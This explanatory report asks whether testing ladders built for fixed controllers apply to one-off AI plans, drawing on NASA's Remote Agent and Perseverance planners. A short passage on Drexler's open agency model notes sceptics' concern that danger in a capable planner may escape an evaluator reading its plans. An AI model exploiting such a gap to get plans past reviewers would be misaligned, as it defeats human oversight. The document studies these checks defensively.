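# Whether graduated-fidelity testing built for fixed controllers transfers to one-off AI plans

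## How a testing ladder earns trust in a fixed controller, and what changes when every plan is new

Graduated-fidelity testing puts a system through a series of tests, which it must pass in order, before anyone relies on it. Each test has higher fidelity than the last, meaning that it more closely reproduces the conditions and consequences of live execution. The series is called a testing ladder, and each test is a rung. The first tests run on a computer model and cost little. Later ones use real equipment, cost more, take longer and can do damage if they go wrong. Makers of cars, aircraft, medical machines and industrial plant all use some form of this testing.

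The ladder suits systems that follow the same rule every time they run. Other systems, including AI systems, make a new plan for each occasion, often only minutes or seconds before they need it. That is too little time to test a plan at every stage of the ladder, and nobody will use the plan again.

### Controllers, planners and plans

A delivery van's cruise control is a controller, a fixed program that turns measurements (the van's speed) into actions (more or less throttle) by the same rule on every run. The van's satellite navigation is a planner, a system that produces plans. A plan is a sequence of actions produced for one occasion and executed once, such as a route around a bridge that is closed that morning. Other planners include schedulers, optimisers and language models.

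The navigation software, like cruise control, is a fixed program between updates. But the driver relies on cruise control's rule, whereas with the navigation system she relies on this morning's route. In particular, she relies on that route not to send her three-metre-high van under a bridge with 2.8 metres of clearance.

### The five rungs

A typical ladder for the cruise control has five rungs. The times in the table are calculated from assumed figures for a test campaign of 3,000 ten-minute drives (500 hours of driving). The assumptions are that the simulations run a hundred times faster than real time, that the maker owns one hardware bench, and that 50 vans run the software in shadow mode and five run it live, each driving for an hour a day.

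| Rung | What is real | What is simulated | Time for 3,000 drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Only the control rule, as equations or a diagram | Van, road, sensors, computer | 5 hours |
| Software-in-the-loop | The program code | Van, road, sensors, computer | 5 hours |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The code and the control unit it runs on | Van, road and the signals from the sensors | 21 days without a break |
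| Shadow mode | Code, control unit, van, road and traffic | Nothing, but the outputs go to a log and not to the throttle | 10 days |
| Limited live operation | Everything, including the consequences | Nothing | 100 days |

Model-in-the-loop testing exposes bad design, such as a rule that overshoots the set speed on a descent or keeps speeding up and slowing down on level road. Developers use it to compare settings before any hardware exists. Software-in-the-loop testing also exposes mistakes made in turning the design into code, such as miles where the design had kilometres, or a crash when a sensor value is missing. Because no hardware is involved, a company can rerun the whole set of tests automatically for each new version.

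Tests on the hardware rung run in real time, so a ten-minute drive takes ten minutes, but they reveal faults in timing, wiring, memory and communication between units. *Validation of Control & Planning*, a master's-level teaching text on autonomous vehicles, describes a cheaper variant. Engineers place a network of virtual control units and data buses between the driving software and the simulator, then switch off a subsystem, such as the steering module, to see whether the vehicle degrades gracefully.

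Shadow mode exposes a new controller to situations that nobody thought to put in a simulator. The controller receives live data and computes what it would do while a person or the older controller drives. Shadow mode can't show how the new controller's actions would change what happens next. If the controller would have slowed down two seconds earlier, the data that follow still come from a van that did not slow down then. The controller's own actions affect what it encounters next only in limited live operation, with few vehicles, chosen roads and a driver ready to take over.

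Each rung is useful only if its results predict what happens higher up. *Introduction to Validation and Verification in Autonomy*, from the same course, describes virtual tests as cheap, fast and safe but inexact, and physical tests as slow, costly, hard to control and accurate by definition. Engineers therefore often use virtual tests to choose the cases for physical ones. In the scheme that *Validation of Control & Planning* sets out, a crude traffic simulator covers a wide grid of situations, a detailed simulator replays the most informative of them, and a few go on to a test track. The text cites a 2020 experiment by Daniel Fremont and colleagues, who took cases from simulation to a closed track. Most of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and most of the safe ones stayed safe. The higher rungs are needed to catch the exceptions. The simulator needs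 testing as well, and ISO (2026), the international standards body, has just published a scheme, ISO/PAS 34506, for qualifying the virtual environments in which companies evaluate automated driving.

### Why one pass counts for later runs

The maker takes a van's cruise control up the testing ladder once, rather than before each journey, and relies on the result for years. It can do so as long as the code has not changed and the van stays within the operating range, meaning the tasks and conditions for which the maker validated the system.

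Regulators write both conditions into law. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver assistance systems that steer and control speed while a human supervises. It requires manufacturers to state "system boundaries", the measurable limits within which the system is designed to assist the driver. It also defines an identifier for the software relevant to approval, so that an authority can tell which version it approved. The evidence comes from an audit of the manufacturer's documents, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring in service. According to the regulation's introduction, these tests cannot cover every case, and combining methods is meant to compensate for that. The UN group that develops such methods for automated vehicles also includes simulation, according to DGITM's *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), a French transport ministry document.

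For machines governed by physics, a modest number of tests can cover a wide range of conditions. If a car stops in time from 80 km/h, it will also stop in time from 60, so testers don't have to try every lower speed. *Introduction to Validation and Verification in Autonomy* calls this property monotonicity and notes that ordinary software lacks it. A program can work for inputs of 60 and 80 but fail at 61 because someone wrote a special case for 61. A planner is this kind of software, and it usually has a far wider range of possible tasks than a speed controller.

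### What a clean record proves

How much trust does a run of successes justify? Suppose the controller fails on each run with some unknown probability p, the same every time, and that runs are independent. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, as Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, explains, set that chance to 5% and solve:

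If (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, then n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

After n clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To claim less than one failure in 1,000 runs at 95% confidence, a tester needs 3,000 clean runs. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists 4,600 for 99% confidence.

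It is easy to read too much into the bound. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a medical case in which doctors give a new contrast agent to 167 patients and see no serious reactions. The old agent caused serious reactions in about 0.15% of patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, for the new agent, so even with no reactions observed, it could cause them twelve times as often as the old one.

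Their own complaint is that the rule ignores what people already know. If doctors expect beforehand that the new agent is about as risky as the old one, and are 95% sure that it is at most five times as risky, the bound from the same 167 patients falls to 0.11%. Software engineers similarly add design reviews and proofs to their test record. This is legitimate, but most of the reduction in the bound then comes from the prior belief rather than the tests.

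With no prior knowledge of a controller, confidence in it builds slowly. If every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the outset, then after n clean runs the chance that the next m are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). A controller with 3,000 clean runs therefore has only about an even chance of another 3,000.

This arithmetic depends on conditions, listed by Ladkin and Littlewood, that real records often fail to meet. The failure probability must stay constant, each run must start from a clean state, and somebody must have noticed every failure. Future inputs must also follow the same distribution as the recorded inputs, and Ladkin and Littlewood insist that a similar distribution is not enough. Their example is a program with a hidden maintenance mode that a rare combination of inputs switches on. The supplier's records never contain that combination, but a new customer's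 data occasionally do, so the program occasionally fails for that customer even though the two sets of inputs otherwise match.

This requirement is stricter than staying within the operating range. If a cruise control is tested mainly on flat motorways and then sold in the Alps, the 3/n bound from the motorway runs no longer holds, even if the controller never leaves its stated range.

Ladkin and Littlewood also describe a client who has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use them as proof of its reliability in a new application. One run of an operating system lasts from start-up to shut-down, and the whole timed sequence of inputs in between counts as a single input. Almost no such sequence ever occurs twice. Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that the new use would have to reproduce exactly the inputs of the old, and they cannot see how anyone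 would show that. The mathematical requirement is slightly weaker, since two samples from the same distribution need not share a single item. But someone still has to justify the belief that the distribution is the same, and they cannot do so from the logs alone when no input ever repeats. Even a fixed program can therefore present nearly the same problem as a one-off plan.

### Where testing runs out

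One failure in 1,000 runs is tolerable for a van's cruise control if the driver can brake. Aircraft flight controls must be far more reliable, and the number of test runs needed to show this is impractical. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a common requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it fails on average once in ten billion hours. The first failure would take about 1.14 million years to appear with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side.

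The two NASA researchers then ruled out the obvious workarounds. One is to find and remove bugs and extrapolate from the improvement. The researchers fitted a trend to data from an earlier experiment in which testers had removed bugs one at a time from several programs. For the first program, the trend implied that 23 bugs had to be removed before the failure rate was low enough, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of real-time testing.

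Another is redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately and the majority of the three outputs decides. If each version fails once in a million executions and the versions fail independently, then at one execution per second the trio fails about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the failure rate could be as high as about one in 100 per hour. No feasible test can determine the actual rate, because the joint failures that matter are too rare to observe. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment on less reliable programs, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence predicts.

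Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini published a similar argument in the same year. More than two decades later, Ladkin and Littlewood cite the two papers together for the finding that statistical evaluation alone is rarely enough to establish confidence in safety software. Ashmore (2014) takes a milder view in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, arguing that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

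Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. The testing required depends on the number of inputs the system receives in service, so testing such a system can be feasible even at one in a billion. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Planners often receive inputs rarely, but the tenth of a second has to cover judging the answer as well as producing it, and judging whether a plan is good can take longer than making it.

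### What a one-off plan breaks

Suppose that testing on every rung of the ladder takes 200 hours. If a controller then runs 10,000 times, that is 1.2 minutes of testing per run, which few people would consider excessive. A plan that runs only once needs all 200 hours for that single run. The delay may be a bigger problem than the money, because 200 hours is more than eight days and a driver who wants to leave at ten past eight can't wait that long.

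A one-off plan strains the statistics as well as the budget, because it is carried out only once. After one clean execution (n = 1), the exact formula gives an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate. That supports almost no claim about the plan, which has by then already been used. A tester can execute the plan 3,000 times in simulation without a failure, with different traffic each time, and quote a bound of 1 in 1,000. But that bound is for the simulator's traffic. How well it applies to the road depends on the simulator's fidelity, and for a one-off plan there may be no time to measure that fidelity on the higher rungs.

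Shadow mode is no use for a single plan. Testing this morning's route in shadow means driving a different route and noting what the first would have advised, and by the time that is done, the morning it was made for is over. A planner can still run in shadow for months. Each day it receives the real deliveries and traffic and proposes routes that nobody drives, and people compare these with the routes drivers took. Shadow mode doesn't show how the system's own actions would change what happens next, and this is a bigger problem for a planner than for a controller, because little can be compared once two routes split at the first junction.

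### Three things to validate instead

If a plan cannot go through the testing ladder, engineers need other evidence to trust it. They can look for that evidence in the plan, in the planner, or in a checker backed by a fallback.

The direct way is a per-plan check, which is any test or calculation applied to one plan before it is executed. For the van, a program might compare the route with a list of bridge heights or simulate the drive. This gives evidence about the actual plan to be executed, but the time available and the fidelity of the model limit how good that evidence is.

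Planner validation means testing the planner on many sample tasks so that people can trust its later plans without fully testing each one. This makes the ladder worthwhile again, because 200 hours of testing now serve every route the planner will ever produce. The 3/n rule also applies again, with sample journeys in place of runs, provided that the samples resemble the journeys to come. But the driver gets only an average across routes. If one route in 2,000 leads under a low bridge, she can't tell from the planner's good record whether today's route is that one.

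A checker is a separate program that accepts or rejects each plan against stated requirements. It applies the same rule to every plan, so it is a fixed program and can earn trust beforehand by climbing the testing ladder, as the cruise control did. Rejecting a plan helps only if the system has a fallback, a safe action or state it can switch to when a plan is rejected or fails. For the van, this could be staying in the yard. A runtime monitor applies the same idea while a plan runs, blocking or replacing an action that would break a requirement.

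This arrangement has two weaknesses. The checker tests only what someone thought to write down, so it can pass a route that clears every bridge but arrives after the shop has closed. The planner and checker can also share a mistake, called a common-cause error, which the checker cannot catch. If both use the same map and the map omits the bridge, the checker will pass the route every time. Knight and Leveson's 27 programs showed that separate authors can make the same mistakes.

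A plan can be checked before execution only if it already exists in a form that something other than the planner can read. A navigation system displays its route, but an AI system that plans and acts in one continuous process may never produce a readable plan. Some proposed designs address this by separating planning from action. In the open agency model of Eric Drexler, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, generative models propose several plans, other systems criticise and compare them, and task-specific agents carry out the chosen one step by step, while separate monitoring guides revisions. The plan passes from one role to the next as a readable document, which a tester can examine at the handover.

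Drexler intends the division for long undertakings, such as building a factory or developing a drug, and leaves tasks with fast decision cycles, such as driving and board games, to single agents. He also stresses that the model describes roles, not the systems that fill them. One very capable AI system could therefore both write the plans and judge them, which would reintroduce the risk of common-cause error. Sceptics object more fundamentally that whatever is dangerous about a capable AI will be in the component that writes the plans, and that an evaluator may not be able to detect it in the text of the plans.

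## The Deep Space 1 planner, whose plans no one reviewed before execution

In May 1999, NASA let an AI program called Remote Agent run the spacecraft Deep Space 1 for parts of one week, the first time an AI system had controlled a NASA spacecraft. Remote Agent made its plans on board and executed them without waiting for approval from Earth. Engineers therefore had to decide whether to trust its plans before those plans existed, and they relied on validating the planner. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000), written by three members of the team, describes how they tested the planner and which problems they left unsolved.

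### From goals to a plan

Ground controllers usually send a spacecraft a sequence of timed commands. Remote Agent instead received goals, such as thrusting with the ion engine for at most 12 hours or spending an hour a day on navigation. An onboard file, the mission profile, listed the goals for the whole experiment.

Planning began when the executive, the component that carries out plans, put the spacecraft into an idle state and requested a plan. The planner then had a fixed time, typically between one and four hours, to search for a schedule without conflicts. It started from the spacecraft's current state and the next batch of goals, and backtracked whenever it reached a dead end. During the search, it obtained how long each turn would take from the attitude-control software and the navigation targets from the navigation software. The executive then carried out the finished plan. If it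 could not repair a fault, it abandoned the plan, returned to an idle state and requested a new plan for the remaining goals.

The spacecraft could stay idle indefinitely without harm, so idling was a good fallback. Ground controllers or the spacecraft's own fault protection could also switch Remote Agent off with a single command. These fallbacks work well when the planner produces nothing, but an incorrect plan is more dangerous because the executive may carry it out until something visibly goes wrong.

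### Choosing a few hundred cases from billions

The planner could fail by finding no plan within its time limit or by producing an incorrect one. Smith and colleagues write that they would ideally have proved that the planner's model of the spacecraft permits only correct plans, but they thought this was almost certainly undecidable in general, so they tested a sample of inputs instead.

Twenty parameters described the planner's inputs. Some had only two values, such as a camera switch that was off or ready. Others, such as the plan's start time, had a huge range, so a test engineer picked a few values that seemed likely to lie at important boundaries, or simply a high, a middle and a low one. The planner made some choices with a pseudo-random number generator, so the generator's seed was also a parameter. Even with so few values for each parameter, there were about 30 billion combinations,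 including impossible ones.

All-pairs selection makes such a number manageable by requiring only that every pair of values from different parameters appears in at least one test case. Suppose there are three parameters with two values each: the camera switch is off or ready, the camera is healthy or faulty, and the spacecraft points at Earth or at an asteroid. That gives eight combinations, but four cases cover all the pairs.

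| Case | Camera switch | Camera | Pointing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Healthy | Earth |
| 2 | Off | Faulty | Asteroid |
| 3 | Ready | Healthy | Asteroid |
| 4 | Ready | Faulty | Earth |

In any two columns, all four combinations of values appear. If the planner goes wrong whenever the switch is ready and the camera is faulty, case 4 will reveal it. But if it goes wrong only when the switch is ready, the camera is healthy and the spacecraft points at Earth, all four cases will pass.

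Going from eight cases to four is a small reduction, but the number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters. A few hundred cases are enough for 80 parameters or more.

Failures in all-pairs cases are hard to diagnose because each case differs from a normal input in several ways. Smith and colleagues therefore added an "all-values" set. They took a normal input that already produced a valid plan and changed one parameter at a time until they had used every chosen value at least once. If a case failed, the changed parameter was responsible. When an all-pairs case with the same value also failed, they assumed the cause was the same and investigated further only if the case still failed after the repair.

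There were 126 all-pairs cases, 119 all-values cases and 22 cases for the planner's interfaces. These add up to 267, but the paper gives a total of 289. The difference is 22, so the interface cases may have been counted twice.

### Programs that judged the plans

Two test oracles, programs that decide whether a test has passed, judged the results. One simply checked that the planner had found a plan in time. The other loaded the plan into a database and checked it against requirements in first-order predicate logic, a formal language for statements about "every" and "some". The requirement that an idle interval must follow every interval of thrusting looks roughly like this:

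For every A: Thrusting(A) → there is some B such that Idle(B) and Follows(B, A).

Feather and Smith explain in *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles* that most of these statements came from the planner's own model, which contained over 200 timing constraints. A translator automatically turned these constraints into database queries. Checking a typical plan took about two minutes. Checking is computationally much easier than planning because the oracle only has to examine one plan, not search for one.

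An oracle that uses only the planner's constraints can catch plans that violate those constraints, but it can't catch a wrong constraint, because the oracle and the planner would share the error (a common-cause error). Smith and colleagues saw little point in validating the model against itself, so they wrote a small, separate set of requirements in logic and had spacecraft engineers review English translations. They admit that the requirements could still be incomplete or the translations wrong.

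The oracle's language was also useful because it could express more than the planner's. Modellers sometimes had to split one obvious rule into several constraints that the planner could accept. Smith wrote the original rule as a single query and checked finished plans against it, which tested whether the constraints together enforced the rule.

The oracle is a checker in the previous section's sense, but it was used to validate the planner on the ground rather than to approve plans in flight.

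### What the tests cost and what they found

One round of tests took about six work-weeks. People spent three weeks updating and debugging the test cases and tools, a week and a half reviewing the oracles' output, and a week filing and closing bug reports. Running the tests took only a tenth of a work-week, less than 2% of the effort.

Half of the work came from changes elsewhere in the project. At least one of the planner's interfaces changed with every software release, sometimes without notice. A test could then pass or fail because its input file no longer meant what the tester intended. Failures to find a plan took longest to diagnose, because the analyst had to search through a record of the planner's backtracking instead of looking for the error in a finished plan.

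The two systematic sets found most of the known planning bugs but only about half of the bugs in the interfaces and in the planning engine, the general search software that works on the model. The table's percentages are calculated from the paper's counts. "Other ways" covers the interface cases and chance discoveries during development.

| Kind of bug | All-values cases | Added by all-pairs cases | Other ways | Share found by the two sets |
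|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan in time | 20 | 12 | 1 | 97% |
| Incorrect plan | 37 | 5 | 9 | 82% |
| Interface | 25 | 3 | 24 | 54% |
| Planning engine | 22 | 5 | 30 | 47% |

The first two rows together account for 88% of the bugs found, but nobody knows how many remained.

Tests that changed one parameter at a time found 104 of the 129 bugs that the two test sets found together. Smith and colleagues infer that testing all triples would add even less than testing all pairs did. They did not test triples, and one bug gives reason for caution. It depended on three quantities: the time the ion engine needed to start, the time until the next navigation window, and the length of the turn from the thrusting direction to the first asteroid. All-pairs testing missed it, and the team found it by luck during integration. An equation linking the three quantities would have shown which values to test,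 but the engineer who picked the values relied on intuition.

### Most planner tests stayed on the lowest rung

*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), the team's own account, describes seven levels of testing, from ordinary workstations to the spacecraft. Most of the planner's testing took place at the lower levels. For each of six software releases, the team ran 269 planner tests on workstations and then 54 tests, many of them repeats, on slower computers with a processor closer to the spacecraft's. On one of the more realistic testbeds, the team ran ten tests of the whole Remote Agent in four weeks.

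There was a good argument for this. The planner took its input and returned a plan, and barely depended on the timing of other software. Its plans should therefore be the same on a workstation as in space, and in the 54 tests they were the same on both kinds of computer. The argument doesn't extend to the executive, which ran several processes at once and constantly depended on timing.

### From six days to two

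Smith and colleagues had concentrated their tests on variations of the two mission profiles they expected to fly, one lasting 12 hours and the other six days. In March 1999, two months before the flight, the Deep Space 1 project imposed new limits. The project did not want Remote Agent to switch the camera off after each use, because of possible thermal effects. It also allowed at most 12 hours of thrusting, so that the spacecraft would stay on course for an asteroid in July. The team cut the six-day profile to two days, deleted five goals and adjusted others. The types of goal and the general structure stayed the same.

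The paper's accounts of what followed are hard to reconcile. According to one passage, the new profiles exposed no new bugs. According to another, the shorter schedule removed the slack between activities, which made the planner backtrack more and caused new failures to find a plan. In a third, late tests on the final profile uncovered two new bugs.

Bernard and colleagues provide most of an explanation. They report many new planner problems in the last four months of the project, and in the vast majority of them the planner worked correctly but ran out of time. If a bug is a mistake in the code or the model, these failures were not bugs. But the paper's own table counts such failures as bugs, and the two late bugs remain unexplained, so the claim of no new bugs is probably too strong.

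Another cause was that the tests had assumed turns take at most 20 minutes, when real ones could take over an hour. Both the shorter profile and the longer turns were about to take the planner outside the operating range in which the team had tested it.

The team had no time to repeat the broad tests, so they redesigned the two-day profile to avoid the troublesome interactions and then tested one variable, the moment of replanning. A fault could force a new plan at any second, so there were 172,800 possible start times in two days. The engineers used their knowledge of the model to identify 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change, and ran 88 cases at, near and between them. The structure stays the same between two such moments, so a few cases can represent thousands of start times. The team found the two late bugs through these tests. They also learned that the planner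 would find no plan at about 0.5% of start times, or roughly 14 minutes in the two days, and prepared procedures for that case.

### The fault in flight

The team had intended to begin with a 12-hour trial in which the spacecraft would execute a plan sent from the ground. An unrelated fault on the spacecraft used up a week, and the project went straight to the two-day experiment. Bernard and colleagues take this as a sign of confidence, though the lost time was clearly also a factor.

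Remote Agent took control on Monday 17 May. During its first planning session, the planner backtracked far more than it had in a rehearsal the day before, under conditions everyone believed were identical. The plan was correct. The team later discovered that the spacecraft and the testbed held different files of asteroid targets, so the planner had solved a slightly different problem from the one in the rehearsal. Bernard and colleagues count this as evidence that the planner could handle late changes, but admit they were uncomfortable when its behaviour differed from the tests.

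On Tuesday morning Remote Agent failed to turn off the ion engine. The plan was fine, but the executive had stopped carrying it out. The cause was a deadlock between two of the executive's threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, explain it from the code:

1. The first thread checks a counter to see whether any new signal has arrived from the second.
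2. It finds none and decides to wait for one.
3. The signal arrives after the check but before the wait begins, so the first thread misses it.
4. The second thread is waiting for a signal from the first, and neither ever continues.

The remedy is to make the check and the wait a single step that nothing can interrupt. The gap between them was so short that the deadlock had never appeared in thousands of runs on the ground or in over 300 hours of system tests. Pecheur concludes in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* that passing a test does not guarantee that concurrent software will give the same result even for the same input, because the threads may interleave differently next time.

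NASA had a method that could find such faults. In 1997 Havelund and colleagues applied model checking, which explores every possible order of events in a simplified model of a program, to another part of the executive. They found five errors, one with exactly the same pattern as the later deadlock. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks, and each automatic search took at most 20 seconds. This work was a trial of the method, not part of flight qualification, and it ended before programmers wrote the code that failed in flight. After the failure, the same group received the source code on a Friday and found the deadlock by Sunday without being told where it was.

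The Remote Agent team had a repair ready within a day or so, but the Deep Space 1 project refused to send it to the spacecraft because nobody had tested it enough. As the flight approached, a review board had already turned down six of the last ten requests to change the software, since every change would have required new tests. The board often preferred to restrict the inputs so that a known bug could not occur. Yet the project accepted a new six-hour set of goals, which the team had designed and tested overnight in about ten hours. New goals, and the new plans that came with them, needed far less testing than new code. On Friday Remote Agent completed the remaining objectives, despite a lost sensor message that proved harmless.

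### No measure of coverage

The planner itself showed no faults in flight, but it made so few plans that, by the rule of three, its record in space supports almost no claim about its failure rate. Smith and colleagues say that they had no objective measure of the reliability they delivered, and that their tests probably left gaps whose size they could not measure.

Testers of ordinary software can track which lines of code their tests have run. This is of little use for a planner, because the same few lines of search code can produce billions of different plans. Smith and colleagues wanted measures based on the planner's model. One would track which constraints the tests had exercised, and in which ways. Another would focus on goals that compete for a resource such as electrical power. The plan oracle already listed the constraints each plan exercised, which supplied some of the raw data,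 but the team had no time to develop a measure from it.

They also worked out what it would take to test goals well beyond the expected profiles. With up to three goals of each type, they would need 140 parameters but only 175 all-pairs cases at three values each, fewer than they ran in any round. However, many of these goal sets would be impossible to achieve. The planner would rightly find no plan for them, and someone would have to tell these correct failures from bugs. This is difficult because deciding in general whether a set of goals is achievable is at least as hard as planning.

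Ten years later, Cesta, Finzi and colleagues (2010), in *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system*, listed work that had mostly taken other approaches. Researchers had used model checking on planning models, including Remote Agent's, and searched formally for undesirable plans that a model would permit. Others had built tools to validate finished plans. Cesta and colleagues added checks of the model and of each plan to a planner for the European orbiter Mars Express, and noted that little earlier work dealt with timeline-based planners like Remote Agent's. Such methods can expose a bad rule or a bad plan, but they don't measure how much of a planner's possible behaviour a set of tests has covered. On this account, planner testers in 2010 still lacked that measure, which the Deep Space 1 team had asked for.

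## Perseverance's two planners, one tested in advance and one checked plan by plan

Remote Agent controlled Deep Space 1 for parts of one week, but the On Board Planner has scheduled the Mars rover Perseverance's daily activities since 5 October 2023. It sets the times at which the rover drives, takes pictures, heats its motors and sleeps. It makes new schedules on Mars many times a day, and nobody on Earth reviews them before the rover acts on them. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre that operates the rover, began its test campaign for the planner two years before handing over control.

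In December 2025 Perseverance also drove two routes written by Claude, a language model. Engineers relied mainly on checking each of these routes before sending it to Mars, whereas they trusted the rover's other planner because of earlier tests.

### From fixed times to time windows

Until October 2023, Perseverance followed a master sequence, a list of commands with fixed times. Operators had to guess how long each drive or observation would take, and they guessed high to be safe. If a drive ended early, the rover stayed awake and idle until the next command was due. Parjan and Gaines's *In OBP We Trust*, the main account of the planner's test campaign, cites a study of the older rover Curiosity in which activities took on average 28% less time than operators had allowed.

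Operators now send a file of up to 100 activities. For each one, the file gives a priority, an expected duration, a window of permitted start times, the parts that need heating, and conditions such as "only after the drive". The mission calls this file a plan, but it doesn't set exact start times. The On Board Planner turns it into a schedule, the one-off sequence of actions that nobody reviews.

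One program, the scheduler, makes the schedule, and another, the plan controller, starts the activities. The plan controller can start an activity early if the rover is idle or late if a motor is still too cold. The scheduler makes a new schedule when an activity fails, ends much earlier or later than expected, or waits too long. It also makes one when the rover wakes up and about once an hour while the rover is awake.

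The scheduler is greedy, meaning it takes activities in order of priority, puts each one in the first place it finds that satisfies the constraints, and does not move it again while making that schedule. Suppose that a panorama has the highest priority, takes an hour and may start at any time from 10:00 to 14:00. A drive has lower priority, takes two hours and must start by 10:30. The scheduler puts the panorama at 10:00, so the drive cannot start until 11:00 and is left out. A planner that backtracks, as Remote Agent's did, would move the panorama to noon and fit in both.

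Accepting worse schedules gives the mission a fast and predictable planner. Speed matters because the rover's 133 MHz processor also has to run all the other flight software. Remote Agent's planner failed mostly by running out of time while backtracking. Perseverance's scheduler never backtracks, so it cannot fail that way. Operators also know the order in which it places activities, so they can often foresee a bad schedule and change a priority or a time window. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering*, admit that experienced operators can be surprised by how "dumb" the system is. They train people to expect that nine times out of ten an activity will start as early as its window allows, even if a later start would save energy.

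### Designing the planner so that people could verify it

JPL started work on the planner in 2016. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that the team estimated the effort needed to verify and validate competing algorithms, and used the estimates when choosing between them.

One choice was how to schedule heating. Mars is colder early in the day, so an early activity needs a longer warm-up. The planner has to work out when to switch on the heater, but the length of the warm-up depends on when it starts. A root-finding algorithm can solve this by guessing, measuring the error and guessing again until the error is small, but the number of guesses can vary, and a badly behaved case may never settle. The team replaced it with a table that the planner reads in reverse, from the time a part must be warm to the time heating must start. The look-up always finishes, and in the same amount of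 time. The team then proved that the whole scheduler terminates by showing that each part of it works on an input of limited size.

They also derived a formula for the running time. With n activities, it has the form

T(n) = an + bn² + cn³,

where a, b and c depend on the number of warm-ups, time intervals and resources that the planner keeps track of. If n doubles, the last term grows eightfold. A limit on the number of activities that the scheduler considers at once therefore also keeps its running time in check, and the flight software has such a limit.

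The scheduler leaves a gap, called the commit window, in which it may not place anything new, because an activity scheduled to start immediately could be late by the time the schedule is ready. A gap long enough for the slowest computation wastes time after a quick one. JPL researchers had built a model that predicted the running time from factors such as the number of activities, and the software could have used it to adjust the gap. Chien reports that the team decided the gain was not worth the extra complexity, including the extra verification, and flew a fixed window. The plan controller recovers some of the lost time by pulling activities forward when the scheduler finishes early.

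Other features are in the flight software but have never been switched on. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) lists several, including preferred start times, pauses for radio contact and activities that expand to use spare energy. Parjan and Gaines had expected expanding activities to arrive with the planner's second release. The reasons for leaving features off differed, but in every case the benefit to operators was too small to justify the work of verifying the feature, preparing operations for it and testing it with operators. Verification was only part of that work, so it does not explain the decisions by itself. Still, leaving the features off kept the operating range closer to what the team had tested.

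### Five rungs, the last of them on Mars

The On Board Planner went up a testing ladder much like a cruise control's.

| Rung | What was real | What the team used it for |
|---|---|---|
| plansim, a light simulator | The scheduling algorithm and basic execution | Trying out and correcting test cases |
| Workstation Testset (WSTS) | The flight software, without flight hardware | Most of the formal tests |
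| Mission System Testbed (MSTB) | The flight software and two rover computers, without motors | Performance, and heating while the rover sleeps |
| Vehicle System Testbed (VSTB) | A nearly identical rover on Earth | Rehearsals with operators |
| Perseverance | Everything | Three limited trials |

WSTS runs six times faster than real time, so a Martian day takes a little over four hours. Several engineers can use it at once, and they can pause the simulation and step through it. The engineers did most of the testing in WSTS in spring 2022, moving up to the MSTB only occasionally, when a test depended on the real computer's speed or on hardware that stays active while the rover sleeps.

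The team used the Earth rover to test the operators' procedures as well as the software. In July 2022 they ran a plan consisting mostly of observations, and in November they ran the first drive under the planner's control. In August 2023 they held a two-week rehearsal with normal staffing and deadlines. The Earth rover carried out one day's plan, and operators used the data it returned to plan the next day. They met all their objectives except the one for heating that continues during the handover from one plan to the next, which they met only partly.

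The three trials on Mars took place between May and July 2023. In the first, the planner had control for about 30 minutes and ran only dummy activities, which moved no mechanism. It started some of them early or late and aborted one that ran too long. The team also practised switching the plan off. The second trial added radio contacts, sleeping, waking and heating, again with dummy activities. In the third, the planner ran the rover for a full Martian day of real engineering and science activities.

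Three trials give almost no information about how often the planner fails. Waldram describes a more modest purpose, to confirm that the results of the many software-only tests applied to the real rover, so the team used the highest-fidelity tests to check the fidelity of the others. That takes far fewer runs than estimating a failure rate, though three trials could still miss a rare difference between simulation and rover.

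The team did not test strictly in order of increasing fidelity either, since the August rehearsal on Earth came after the trials on Mars. This was reasonable because the trials used plans made by hand well in advance, while the rehearsal tested whether operators could produce such plans every day and on time.

Even after October 2023, the planner had limited freedom. In the first release, activities could shrink, grow or shift a little, but they stayed in a fixed order. Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* that software on Earth automatically added constraints to every plan to enforce that order. They considered the extra programming worthwhile because it built trust and let the team spread out the verification. By May 2024, the planner had the remaining capabilities the team wanted, including reordering and optional activities, which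 the rover performs only if it has time and energy left.

### What the tests covered

The team turned the aims of the first release into 154 requirements and tested them in 32 verification activities, each a set of related test cases. A table linked every requirement to the tests that provided evidence for it.

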